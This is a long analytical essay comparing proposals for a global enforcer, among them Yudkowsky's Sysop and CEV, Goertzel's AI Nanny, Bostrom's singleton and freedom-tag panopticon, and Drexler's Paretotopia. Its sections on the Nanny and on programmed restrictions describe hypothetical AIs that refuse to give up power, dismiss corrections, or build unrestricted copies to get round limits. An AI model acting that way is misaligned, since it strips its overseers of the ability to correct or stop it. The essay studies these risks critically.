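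Self-repair works only if the flawed method leaves people with enough good judgement to recognise the flaw. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which only 20 percent of people care about fairness once the AI has extrapolated their wishes. The other 80 percent might, at no loss to themselves, adopt a rule that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. He calls this "a real possibility" under his design, although the Sysop was supposed to prevent such torture. A bill of rights would rule it out, but he thinks that programmers who wrote one in advance would in effect be taking over the world.

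Yudkowsky does allow one safeguard, a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI starts and either approves it or shuts everything down. The judge may not adjust the outcome, because that would be another way of ruling the world. But a veto could also block a moral improvement. Yudkowsky notes that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000. A judge from that period might have cancelled the abolition of slavery after seeing where it led.

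Once the AI is running, people would struggle to check its conclusions. Yudkowsky guesses that it should not argue with humanity or even show its reasoning, since people need to develop their own philosophies and might otherwise ask the machine for answers. The worry about dependence is sensible, but critics could not see which step of the extrapolation had gone wrong. He expects direct voting to take over as people become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, the machine's model of a citizen would determine how much her actual objection counts.

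CEV therefore moves errors from the rules to the method. It could correct a moral blind spot that people would overcome if they thought harder, but it would do much less to correct mistakes about whom to include. Sotala and Yampolskiy still consider value learning, the family of approaches that includes CEV, the most reliable long-term route if anyone can make it work. They warn that the computation might be enormous, and that the AI would have to behave safely before it had finished working out what people want.

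### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, considered plans such as CEV far too speculative. He proposed a less ambitious machine to protect humanity while people work out how to create something better. It would be only "mildly superhuman", although by this he means as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world, both online and physical, and would control a large force of robots, along with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. Its programmed goals would include:

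- leaving those goals unchanged, and not raising its own intelligence quickly
- handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- helping to abolish human disease, involuntary human death and shortages of things like food, water and housing
- preventing technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- avoiding actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance
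- staying open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful humans suggest that it may be misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel bases the proposal on five premises. The first three are that people cannot practically halt technological progress, that this progress lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, and that humans are becoming less able to monitor it. The fourth is that an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely launch the Singularity, the explosive change he expects once machines far surpass human intelligence. The fifth is a value judgement that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable.

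Goertzel himself dislikes the idea of an AI Nanny and compares it to government, which he calls odious but necessary. The Nanny's duties are broader than a liberal singleton's, since it works on health and poverty as well as peace. The physicist Max Tegmark's "gatekeeper", from his book *Life 3.0* (2017), has the narrower task of preventing anyone from building another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible with everything else.

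Three of the Nanny's goals could help people correct its mistakes: the limited term, the deference to majorities and the openness to reinterpretation.

### The 200-year term

An expiry date means that nobody has to persuade the Nanny to give up power. People could spend its term finding out what was wrong with its goals and designing a successor with better ones. But 200 years is about eight generations, and Goertzel calls the number somewhat arbitrary. He accepts that if researchers solved the problem of Friendly AI after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, although his wording, "within 200 years", seems to permit an earlier handover.

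The Nanny would also hand control to a more intelligent AI, not to people. Somebody would have to develop that AI while the Nanny was suppressing technologies that could threaten its own position. The Nanny would therefore have to distinguish its legitimate successor from a dangerous rival, and would have a large influence on what came next. If no acceptable successor existed after 200 years, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. Any mistaken values in its other goals would carry over unless people revised those goals too.

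Not every version of the proposal has a time limit. Goertzel's journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also allows for a Nanny that would hold off the Singularity forever.

### Deference to a strong majority

To apply the rule about majorities, the Nanny would predict what people would think of an action if they knew about it in advance, rather than hold a vote. This would be a smaller extrapolation than CEV's, because it would assume only that people knew about the action and would not consider how their values might develop. The prediction could depend heavily on how the Nanny described the action. A plan that people would reject as a whole might pass if it were split into many harmless-looking steps.

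A "strong majority" presumably means more than a simple majority. If the threshold were two-thirds, the Nanny could do something that 60 percent of humanity opposed. Small minorities would get no protection, and nothing would stop the Nanny from doing a wrong that most people supported.

The rule also restrains only the Nanny's own actions. Under it, a majority could not order the Nanny to act or replace one of its goals. The rule could conflict with the Nanny's duty to suppress dangerous technology. If 80 percent of people wanted to develop a machine that the Nanny considered a threat, the Nanny would have to break one instruction or the other, and Goertzel's list does not rank them.

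### Openness to having misread its goals

The last goal comes closest to a right of appeal. Critics could tell the Nanny that it had misunderstood an instruction, and it would have to take the suggestion seriously. This could help because a machine might follow an instruction literally in a way that no founder intended.

However, the Nanny has to be open-minded only about whether it has misread its goals. If the founders chose a bad goal and the Nanny understood it perfectly, a critic of that goal would be asking for a change of goals, which the Nanny is strongly inhibited from making. The Nanny would also decide which critics were intelligent and thoughtful, and being open-minded wouldn't oblige it to agree with them.

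Goertzel concedes that the machine might misunderstand this instruction too, and then wrongly dismiss every complaint about the other instructions. He calls this a tough problem with no perfect solution, and argues that people should compare the risks with those of the alternatives.

### If the Nanny did not comply

A president who stays on after losing an election may face courts, foreign governments and soldiers who refuse to obey. The Nanny would have no such opponents. Its robots would not mutiny, and anyone hoping to remove it in year 201 would have had to develop the means under two centuries of surveillance. Whether it complied with all three goals would depend on how its builders had designed it.

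Goertzel sees no reason why a machine designed to pursue certain goals would want to change them. He argues that "power corrupts" is a fact about human psychology. This argument addresses the risk that a Nanny would betray its goals better than the risk that it would misunderstand them. A Nanny that had misread its term or its duty to listen would refuse to comply without any change of motive. Sotala and Yampolskiy are less confident about programmed restrictions in general, because an AI might treat a restriction as an obstacle to its other goals and look for a way around it. An AI that was reluctant to improve itself, for example, might build a copy without that reluctance.

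People could keep a way to override the machine. Goertzel argues that its builders would be afraid to keep a secret override, because others might capture and torture them for the password. He recommends an open, international and democratic process to reduce the danger. Such a process could also create an official override, for example one that any seven of ten governments could use together. That would give the three goals an outside enforcer, but those governments would then be the highest authority, and the problem of restraining the centre would return.

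Testing offers some protection. Goertzel wants people to see how the Nanny behaves before they give it too much power, and at that stage they could presumably still switch it off. But a trial of five or ten years would reveal little about whether it would step down after 200 years as promised. Goertzel's only answer is "Oops" when he imagines somebody finding a fatal flaw soon after the launch.

The Nanny may be no easier to build than an AI that acts freely. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that it would need precisely specified goals to stop other AIs without harming human interests, and they are not sure that these would be easier to define than the goals of a freely acting AI. They conclude that the idea seems promising but that it is unclear whether anyone could make it work. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon are more pessimistic. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, they suggest that a safe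 Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. If they are right, the case for the Nanny is much weaker, because it is meant to gain time for solving those problems.

### Digital minds under the Sysop and CEV

As Yudkowsky describes it, the Sysop would handle the test case, a founding charter that gives rights only to humans, better than Archipelago could. Abolitionists would not have to persuade anyone, because the Sysop protects any being that can feel and would stop an owner from abusing a digital mind even if all her neighbours approved. The rule about new citizens would also give each digital mind some property of its own, making it less dependent on its maker.

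All this depends on the Sysop's ability to tell which minds can feel. If it overlooked some kind of mind, it would treat those minds as property and stop anyone in the Solar System from rescuing them. Makers of new minds would have a reason to design them to fall just short of the Sysop's test, because the makers could then avoid giving them any property. A rule that protects wills would also give the Sysop no clear reason to help a worker built to enjoy service, since nobody overrides the worker's will.

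CEV might correct a "humans only" rule long before a political campaign could. The argument for digital minds is sound in this example, so people who knew more and thought longer would probably find it. If they were also closer to the people they wished to be, they might care less about their profits, whereas the abolitionists Anderson studied had to argue with slaveholders as they were.

The digital minds, however, would have no part in the process. Yudkowsky would start from the humans alive at the time and let the majority of their extrapolated wishes decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Citizenship for digital minds would presumably be decided in a similar way. Even if they were granted it, a Last Judge might look at a future in which software owned planets and switch the AI off.

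The extrapolation could also harm digital minds directly. To predict what people would want, the AI has to model them, and a detailed enough model might be a person whom the AI creates and then deletes. Yudkowsky considers requiring that no simulation be sentient, but he worries that this could distort or block the extrapolation on some moral questions, including what makes a simulation sentient. The abolitionists need the extrapolation to answer a very similar question correctly.

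### Digital minds under the Nanny

Goertzel's goals for the Nanny concern human disease and death, what a majority of humans oppose, and what thoughtful humans suggest. They leave out digital minds even before the founders add a rule of their own. The Nanny might also be the largest owner of such minds. If the software in its service robots could feel, the Nanny would be using unfree labour to end human poverty.

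Abolitionists could invoke the reinterpretation clause. They might argue that "human" was always meant to include minds copied from human brains, so deleting one is an involuntary human death. An open-minded Nanny could accept that. The argument would not work for AIs built from scratch, because the founders did mean to exclude them, and the Nanny would be reading its goals correctly in excluding them.

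The majority clause would help digital workers only if a strong majority would object to the Nanny's own use of them. Even then, it would not require the Nanny to free workers owned by others. Human governments might still pass laws to free those workers, but the Nanny is also supposed to control technology like minds that can copy and improve themselves. The Nanny might let the workers leave their owners and then prevent them from making copies, upgrading themselves or running their own computers.

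If people recognised the wrong in year 30, they would have to wait 170 years for a ruler with different goals. They could use that time to persuade others and design a successor that took digital minds into account. The Nanny would still have to accept that successor as safe, and it might see concern for digital minds as a threat to the humans in its care.

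## Bostrom's singleton with many independent agents inside it

Yudkowsky and Goertzel each described a particular machine, but Bostrom's argument applies to any single power at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, written in 2005 and published in 2006, he argues that such a power could solve problems that rival states may not be able to. He also explains why a bad one would be hard to escape, and suggests that a good one might protect itself by keeping many different societies alive inside it.

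### Four problems for rival powers

Bostrom names four things a singleton might prevent. One is an arms race, which is expensive even if war never comes and could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough. Another is a race to colonise space, which the economist Robin Hanson has modelled. He predicts that, without a singleton, the competitors would burn up the resources of space as they spread.

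A singleton could also prevent extreme inequality. If one state, elite or individual gained a decisive technological lead, it could harm everyone else or take an enormous share of the world's resources. The winner might well found its own singleton, so Bostrom's argument here is partly about timing. People who create a singleton before anyone has such a lead could divide the benefits more fairly. The remaining problem is harmful evolution, in which competition gradually favours ways of life that nobody would have chosen.

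A short list of rules could deal with arms races, since the enforcer could ban certain weapons and send inspectors. The other problems would require more rules. To stop a scramble for space, the enforcer must decide who gets which territory. To prevent extreme inequality, it must decide how much wealth is too much, and to steer evolution, it must decide which ways of life to encourage.

Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine could enforce a few background conditions so subtly that people would hardly notice it from day to day. He warns against assuming that every singleton would have the faults of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand its own powers. But few people would think to criticise an enforcer they don't notice. People who argue about taxes and police officers because they have to deal with them may never question a rule that quietly makes certain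 things impossible.

### What competition could destroy

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives the most attention to harmful evolution, the least familiar of the four problems. Bostrom argues that the emergence of minds, language and science does not show that evolution tends towards better things, because survivors would see a history of progress however unlikely it had been. If life died out on 99.9 percent of planets before producing intelligent observers, those on the remaining planets would still look back on a long record of success.

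Bostrom describes two ways in which progress could continue while everything people care about disappears. In one, people upload their minds to computers and copy themselves. To compete, the copies start to rent specialised modules for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for decisions about their personal lives. Those who insist on doing these things themselves are gradually outcompeted. The economy could end up run by systems more intricate than anything alive today. It would be extremely productive, but none of the systems would be conscious, so nobody would benefit.

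In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but competition leaves them time only for work. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help future minds do so.

An obvious objection is that nature is full of extravagance. Peacocks grow enormous tails because only a healthy bird can sustain one, and people may write poetry or throw parties for similar reasons. Bostrom replies that future minds might reproduce without sex, and that an auditor could certify their abilities using fewer resources than a display would. Some displays also aren't worth preserving, such as those of Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, who competed for prestige by publicly destroying great quantities of wealth.

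Bostrom calls people who value more than efficiency "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing. Even if they could keep what they own and live as they like, their share of the world's wealth could shrink to almost nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that they start with 99 percent of it and increase their wealth by 2 percent a year, while their single-minded rivals increase theirs by 3 percent. After about 470 years the two groups would be equally rich, and after 1,000 years the eudaemonic agents would hold less than 1 percent. Bostrom would count this as a disaster even if nobody robbed them, because their rivals would have used up resources that could have supported better lives.

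Bostrom doesn't expect markets to prevent it. The more productive agents might steal from the others or persuade governments to favour them, and some eudaemonic agents or their descendants might change their values. Each person might also want eudaemonic life to continue but leave somebody else to pay for it. Banning the dangerous variants from the start would require a frozen society that allowed no experiments, and some people alive today would willingly become such variants.

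Bostrom would prefer to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the kinds of minds people value. In the illustration above, an annual tax of about 1 percent on the rivals' wealth would keep the shares steady. A single country could not maintain such a policy for long because countries without the tax would outgrow it, but a singleton has no competitors and so could maintain it.

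The tax could be low, but someone would have to decide who pays it, which requires a view about which minds matter. Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. The founders in the test case disagree, and their charter gives rights only to humans. Their tax office might class every digital mind as unconscious machinery, and then tax or ban a community of digital people to protect conscious life.

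Bostrom does not claim either scenario is the likely outcome. He also says a singleton could be a minimal structure that allows novelty and experiment, because it could always step in later if something turned out badly. That would be more permissive than a ban, but every experiment would last only as long as the singleton tolerated it.

### When the singleton itself goes bad

A state can also turn bad, but Bostrom points out that other states limit the damage, a check that a bad singleton would not face. Other states may overtake a country that has ruined its economy, or invade it. Some of its people may emigrate. Foreign science and technology may filter in, and a more successful society elsewhere may inspire reform or revolution.

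This danger and the case for a singleton both depend on the absence of rivals. A country that stagnates loses out to competing states, and so can one that spends its wealth on things other than growth. Without rivals, a singleton could protect art and friendship indefinitely, but it could just as easily keep a foolish economic policy or a cruel law.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He cites the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. The trend could stop short of a single world power, and he notes that some technologies, such as cryptography, might make strong central control harder. But he warns that a singleton might become permanently stable once it had good enough surveillance or mind control.

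### Societies inside the singleton

Bostrom answers his own objection in a single parenthetical sentence, saying that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an "internal ecology" of different societies. This would restore some of the lost protections for those societies, but very little protection against the enforcer.

| Protection in a world of many states | Between societies inside a singleton | Against the enforcer |
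|---|---|---|
| Rivals overtake a failing state | Works if the enforcer lets societies compete and fail | None, because it has no rivals |
| Other states invade or intervene | Only the enforcer may do this | None, because nobody is strong enough |
| People emigrate | Works if the enforcer protects exit and another society admits them | None, because the same enforcer rules everywhere |
| Knowledge arrives from elsewhere | Works if the enforcer lets it circulate | Societies may discover something useful, but the enforcer may ignore it |
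| A better society sets an example | Works wherever societies may follow different rules | Works only if the enforcer is willing to learn |

Action by a single enforcer may be better than invasion, since wars kill people whether or not they bring reform. The other protections between societies could work much as they do now. For example, if one society banned a useful medicine, its citizens could see people in neighbouring societies recovering and demand a change.

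All of this depends on the enforcer's continued goodwill. Bostrom attributes the policy of diversity to a *good* singleton. A bad one would have a reason to abandon it, because a thriving free society would show everybody else what they lacked. Nobody could stop the enforcer from closing borders, merging societies or giving them all the same schools.

Internal diversity is more useful against an honest mistake. As in Nozick's framework, one society could free its digital minds, and a well-meaning enforcer might learn from the example that it had misjudged those minds. This works only if the charter lets each society decide who counts as a person, so founders would have to permit disagreement about some of the principles they felt surest of. They could not, however, let a society experiment with conquest.

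The societies could not be strong enough to defeat the enforcer, but they would be safer if they shared in its decisions. Bostrom's definition allows this, because a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives can set its goals, and a stable alliance of leading powers counts as a singleton. The societies could then change the rules by voting, and they would be protected as long as the enforcer had to obey the vote.

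### Caplan on why tyrannies end

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's edited book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan warns against world government. He asks why the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last longer. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. As Caplan noted in a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao.

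Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime can outlive its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to learn from them to avoid falling dangerously far behind, but doing so shows its future leaders how people live abroad, and some of them lose faith. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises Caplan's chapter as concluding that a totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because its leaders would have no freer society to compare with their own.

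Internal diversity would partly answer Caplan. Young officials of the enforcer could still travel through free societies and come home with doubts. But he also sees any technology that solves the succession problem as a great danger, and a machine enforcer would solve it completely, because it would not age or have to hand power to a younger official with different ideas.

A liberal singleton would not begin as a totalitarian regime. At the start of *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan observes that totalitarian regimes used most of their brutality to turn ordinary people into willing servants, and needed only a small fraction of it to stay in power. An enforcer that only wanted to keep the peace would not have that aim. The danger is that someone else might take it over, or that its aims might change.

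On Econlib in 2008, Caplan quoted his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, and admitted that it involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower because most long-lasting tyrannies would not be perpetual. That misses part of his point, since he was estimating the chance of a tyranny that lasted a thousand years, not forever.

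A later version of the 80,000 Hours profile gives a better reason for doubt. A would-be eternal tyranny must dominate much of the world, then eliminate external competition, internal resistance, and political and social change, and it seems unlikely to succeed at every step. But a singleton would already have eliminated external competition, so anyone who captured it would have fewer steps left. *Planet in Peril*, which proposes a global federal government, acknowledges that one nation or group might seize control and create an "Orwellian superstate".

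Caplan also argues that people underrate moderation and inaction, and that unification may be a greater threat than the dangers it is supposed to prevent. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, replies that anarchy has risks too. Settling the argument would require comparing the two risks. If a divided world had a 1 percent chance of an irreversible catastrophe each century, the chance over a thousand years would be almost 10 percent, higher than Caplan's 5 percent. But his figure also covers futures in which nobody creates a world government, so he would presumably give a higher figure if one already existed.

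One reader of the 2005 post suggested that a world government might be harder to corrupt than a nation, because a would-be dictator could not use a foreign enemy as an excuse for extraordinary powers. Another reader doubted this, noting how easily governments already ignore their constitutional limits. A dictator would not need a foreign enemy if people were frightened enough of terrorists or a dangerous invention. Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify world government.

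### The urn of inventions

Bostrom later examined how dangerous an invention would have to be to justify such powers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot un-invent a technology, and Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck.

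Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead discovered how to make a bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might close physics departments, but someone would leak or rediscover the secret. If they banned glass, broken pieces would remain everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, society survives through paid informants, constant police raids and perhaps on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials.

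The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives this condition three features:

- States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
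- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

The kind of black ball determines how large an enforcer needs to be. If the danger is that a nuclear power could safely strike first, a singleton could order states to dismantle their weapons and could send inspectors. This would intrude on governments but hardly affect anyone else. If the danger comes from small harms by millions of people, as with a much worse version of global warming, the enforcer could make every state regulate pollution and would not have to catch every offender in advance.

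Cheap weapons of mass destruction are much harder to deal with. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon regardless of the punishment. In a population of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. Even if police stopped 99 percent of them, 80 would succeed, and if each destroyed a city, civilisation might not recover. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people with such motives might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because some inventions might let a single attacker kill almost everyone.

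Any liberal singleton would include a rule against mass murder, but the power needed to enforce it would depend on technology. As long as mass murder requires a large factory, the enforcer can watch factories. If someone could do it at a kitchen table, the enforcer would have to watch people inside their homes, even though the founders might have written the same short charter.

The enforcer would also have to watch everywhere. Bostrom argues that if one attack could kill billions, the world could not accept even a single state without adequate controls. A well-governed country that refused them because its constitution protected privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates. People who valued privacy could have founded their own island in Alexander's Archipelago, but Bostrom's enforcer would have to install cameras there too.

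### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive monitoring could involve. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can monitor them.

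As protections, the system would blur intimate parts of the body and could hide people's identities until an investigation needed them, and software and human supervisors would watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, the system sends an anonymized recording to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see the full version only if at least ten vote for further investigation. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways someone could use such a system.

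Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system could save money overall by nearly eliminating many forms of crime.

Mistakes might therefore be a bigger obstacle than money. Suppose 8,000 people are planning attacks, and the software detects 99 percent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the world's other 8 billion people (these error rates are invented). It would flag about 7,900 plotters and 8 million innocent people. Officers could quickly clear most of the innocent, but frightened societies might be less patient. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

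### Dissent under constant monitoring

Bostrom acknowledges that people who believe everything they say goes on record may become guarded and conventional, and that those with unusual beliefs could no longer remain anonymous. A despot could also use the surveillance system to prevent rebellion. Encryption would not protect people, because the cameras could see whatever they typed or read on their screens.

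A free press could survive all this, at least formally, but the damage would come earlier, when a few people with a strange idea are still working out whether they believe it. In the test case, someone who suspects that digital workers can suffer might want to talk privately to one of them, or to an engineer who could lose their job for discussing it. Under the freedom tag, no such conversation would be private, because neither person could be sure that no officer was listening.

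Bostrom limits his argument to the power to suppress actions that a very large supermajority strongly opposes, and his description of the default condition uses a figure of more than 99 percent. If respected, this limit would stop a narrow majority from using the tags against its political opponents. It would protect much less against a moral mistake that nearly everyone shares. If more than 99 percent of people regarded freeing a digital worker as a dangerous theft, the limit would not protect the first rescuers from being suppressed.

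Monitoring would also make the enforcer harder to correct. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, political progress might end, because the regime might never permit an experiment that could show a better way. The variety of societies inside the singleton is supposed to provide such experiments, but the freedom tag would let the enforcer watch all of them closely and easily stop any it disliked.

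One compromise would be to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom takes this seriously because a black ball might give only hours or days of warning, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He admits this would mean preparing "turnkey totalitarianism", which someone could activate out of panic or malice. Designers could reduce the danger with structured transparency, which limits what each official can see and requires the consent of several independent parties. He also suggests that a careful project in calm times might prevent a more oppressive one during a crisis. That is possible, but the people who started the careful project might not be in charge when the crisis came.

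### How small the enforcer could stay

Bostrom doesn't recommend the freedom tag. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In the paper, he says little about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government because he thinks they are already well known, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits would outweigh them.

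The argument is also no reason to make a singleton liberal. Bostrom notes that, in theory, one superpower could protect civilization from a black ball if it became dominant enough to impose its will on everyone else in an emergency. Protection for dissent would need a separate justification, and its defenders would have to uphold it against people who could plausibly say that lives were at stake.

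Some critics question whether the danger calls for such a general response. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that one invention can reduce the danger of another, so different technologies may have different antidotes. Bostrom partly agrees. He wants researchers to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones where they can, but points out that this will not be enough if destruction remains easier than defence.

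Bostrom's practical suggestions are much more modest than the Panopticon. Governments could track dangerous biological materials, check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and let a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of allowing everyone to own a synthesis machine. A singleton that relied on such measures could leave most people alone, but only while the dangerous steps required specialised equipment or skills. If those became as common as glass and batteries, the singleton would have to choose between accepting the risk and monitoring everyone.

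## Drexler's Paretotopia: abundance and mutual verification instead of a ruler

Bostrom's singleton stops arms races and conquest because one agency has the power to forbid them. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks rival powers could stop them by agreement. He argues that advanced AI could make the world so rich that fighting for a larger share would hardly be worth the risk. It could also help states defend themselves and check on each other well enough to feel safe without a single ruler.

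In a talk in London, Drexler (2018) called this kind of future "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), Drexler uses a slightly looser standard, looking for futures that would leave almost everyone better off than today and almost no one worse off.

### What a thousandfold increase would change

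Drexler considers two countries, Northland and Southland, that each hold half of the world's resources. If the total is fixed at 1, each has 0.5 and can gain only at the other's expense. He asks how their incentives would change if the total grew to 1.5, and if it grew to 1,000.

He measures value on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a country's resources is worth the same whether it starts rich or poor. A country that moves from 0.5 to x gains ln(x ÷ 0.5). If the total grows to 1.5 and the countries split it equally, each has 0.75 and gains ln 1.5, or 0.41. If Northland takes 90 percent instead, it has 1.35 and gains ln 2.7, or 0.99. Southland is left with 0.15, a change of ln 0.3, or −1.20.

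| | Total grows to 1.5 | Total grows to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's gain from an equal split | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| Northland's gain from taking 90 percent | 0.99 | 7.50 |
| Southland's result if Northland takes 90 percent | −1.20 | 5.30 |
| Chance of success at which a grab starts to pay | 41 percent | 92 percent |

With a total of 1,000, even the loser ends up with 200 times what it started with.

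Drexler says that greed brings risk, but he does not work out how much risk would deter it. The last row of the table uses his assumptions to do so, though the calculation is not his. In that row, a failed grab puts Northland back where it started, with a gain of zero. When the total is 1.5, Northland chooses between a certain gain of 0.41 and a possible gain of 0.99, so a grab pays if it is more than 41 percent likely to succeed. When the total is 1,000, the certain gain is 6.91 and the possible gain is 7.50, so the chance of success must be more than 92 percent.

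A successful grab is worth 0.59 more than an equal split in both columns. So in this model, abundance leaves winning just as attractive but makes losing worse, because a country that fails misses out on a thousandfold gain.

The result therefore depends heavily on what happens if the grab fails. If Northland could try to take 90 percent and still receive an equal share when it failed, it would have nothing to lose by trying, however rich the world became. If failure meant a war that destroyed 99 percent of what Northland had at the start, it would need about a 90 percent chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile when the total was 1.5, and about 95 percent when the total was 1,000. In that case abundance adds little deterrence, because the prospect of ruin already provides most of it. Drexler's argument matters most for conflicts that a country could lose without being destroyed.

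### Small steps, status and power

Drexler says that decision-makers must face what is in effect a single choice covering the whole thousandfold expansion, and that a series of small choices would not have the same effect. If the economy grew by 50 percent seventeen times in a row, it would become almost a thousand times larger, but each time the countries would face the figures in the table's left-hand column, where a 41 percent chance of success would be enough to tempt one of them.

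Drexler gives 3.5 percent a year as the usual rate of global growth, at which a thousandfold increase would take about 200 years. No government plans that far ahead, so his argument depends on AI making growth much faster. In the talk he mentioned energy on the scale of the Solar System. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) urges people who expect such things within a few years of AI research being automated to think harder about what it would take to build them. However, Drexler's argument could hold with much less growth. On the same assumptions, a tenfold increase would raise the break-even chance to 80 percent, and the loser would still have twice what it began with.

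Drexler also doubts that a logarithmic scale accurately describes what people want. On that scale, going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. He thinks most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling a windfall that had already changed their lives. This helps his argument, because the extra gain from a grab would shrink as the shared gain grew. It also helps that people eventually have enough of some things, and that many people can use the same software or knowledge at once.

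Status is harder to deal with. In the talk, Drexler imagined abolishing poverty without changing how anyone ranks in wealth, so that billionaires build starships while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy a billionaire who wants to stay on top, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that wants to overtake its rival, because 90 percent of the world is nine times as much as 10 percent, whatever the total.

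Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) adds that figures based on material welfare may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary or reclaiming sacred national soil. He also accepts that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear keep old conflicts going after their material causes have faded. In his talk, he said that fighting over the South China Sea, for example, would look absurd in a rich future. But a government that cares about the islands themselves, and not only the resources around them, might still think they were worth fighting over.

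### AI without a ruler's job

Yudkowsky and Goertzel each proposed a machine that would hold final power. Drexler thinks this misunderstands what advanced AI has to be. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of 27 of his essays, he describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". This resource gives people a greater capacity to design, build and deploy complex systems.

Drexler argues that intelligence need not come with a drive for self-preservation. In his account, we expect the two to go together because every intelligent creature we know descends from animals that survived. Developers, however, select AI models for how well they perform tasks, and a model's own survival is not part of the training objective. Drexler accepts that a system with unbounded, persistent goals would tend to seek resources and protect itself, but he argues that such goals depend on how people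 design systems and assign tasks, and do not follow from high capability.

Drexler would organise AI for a large undertaking much as people organise a space programme. Several systems would propose competing plans, while others looked for flaws. Humans would choose between the plans with AI advice. Specialised systems would then carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets, and separate monitors would check their work. Each plan would include a way to revise it. Drexler thinks the results could be trustworthy even if nobody fully trusts the individual systems, because the competitors, critics and monitors would have different jobs and no shared goal.

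Such an arrangement would be far easier to correct than the AI Nanny. If people realised they had chosen a bad goal, they could choose another plan without having to persuade a machine to give up control. But the critics would catch an error only if at least one of them did not share it, and systems trained in similar ways might overlook the same thing. The arrangement would also serve whoever made the choices, including a dictator.

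Drexler's argument shows at most that nobody needs to build an AI that pursues its own long-term goals. He acknowledges that somebody might build one anyway. States would then need protection from that machine as well as from each other.

### Defences that do not threaten

A rich country can still be unsafe, and a rich neighbour can buy more weapons. Even weapons meant only for defence may frighten the country next door into arming itself, which then frightens the first country. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

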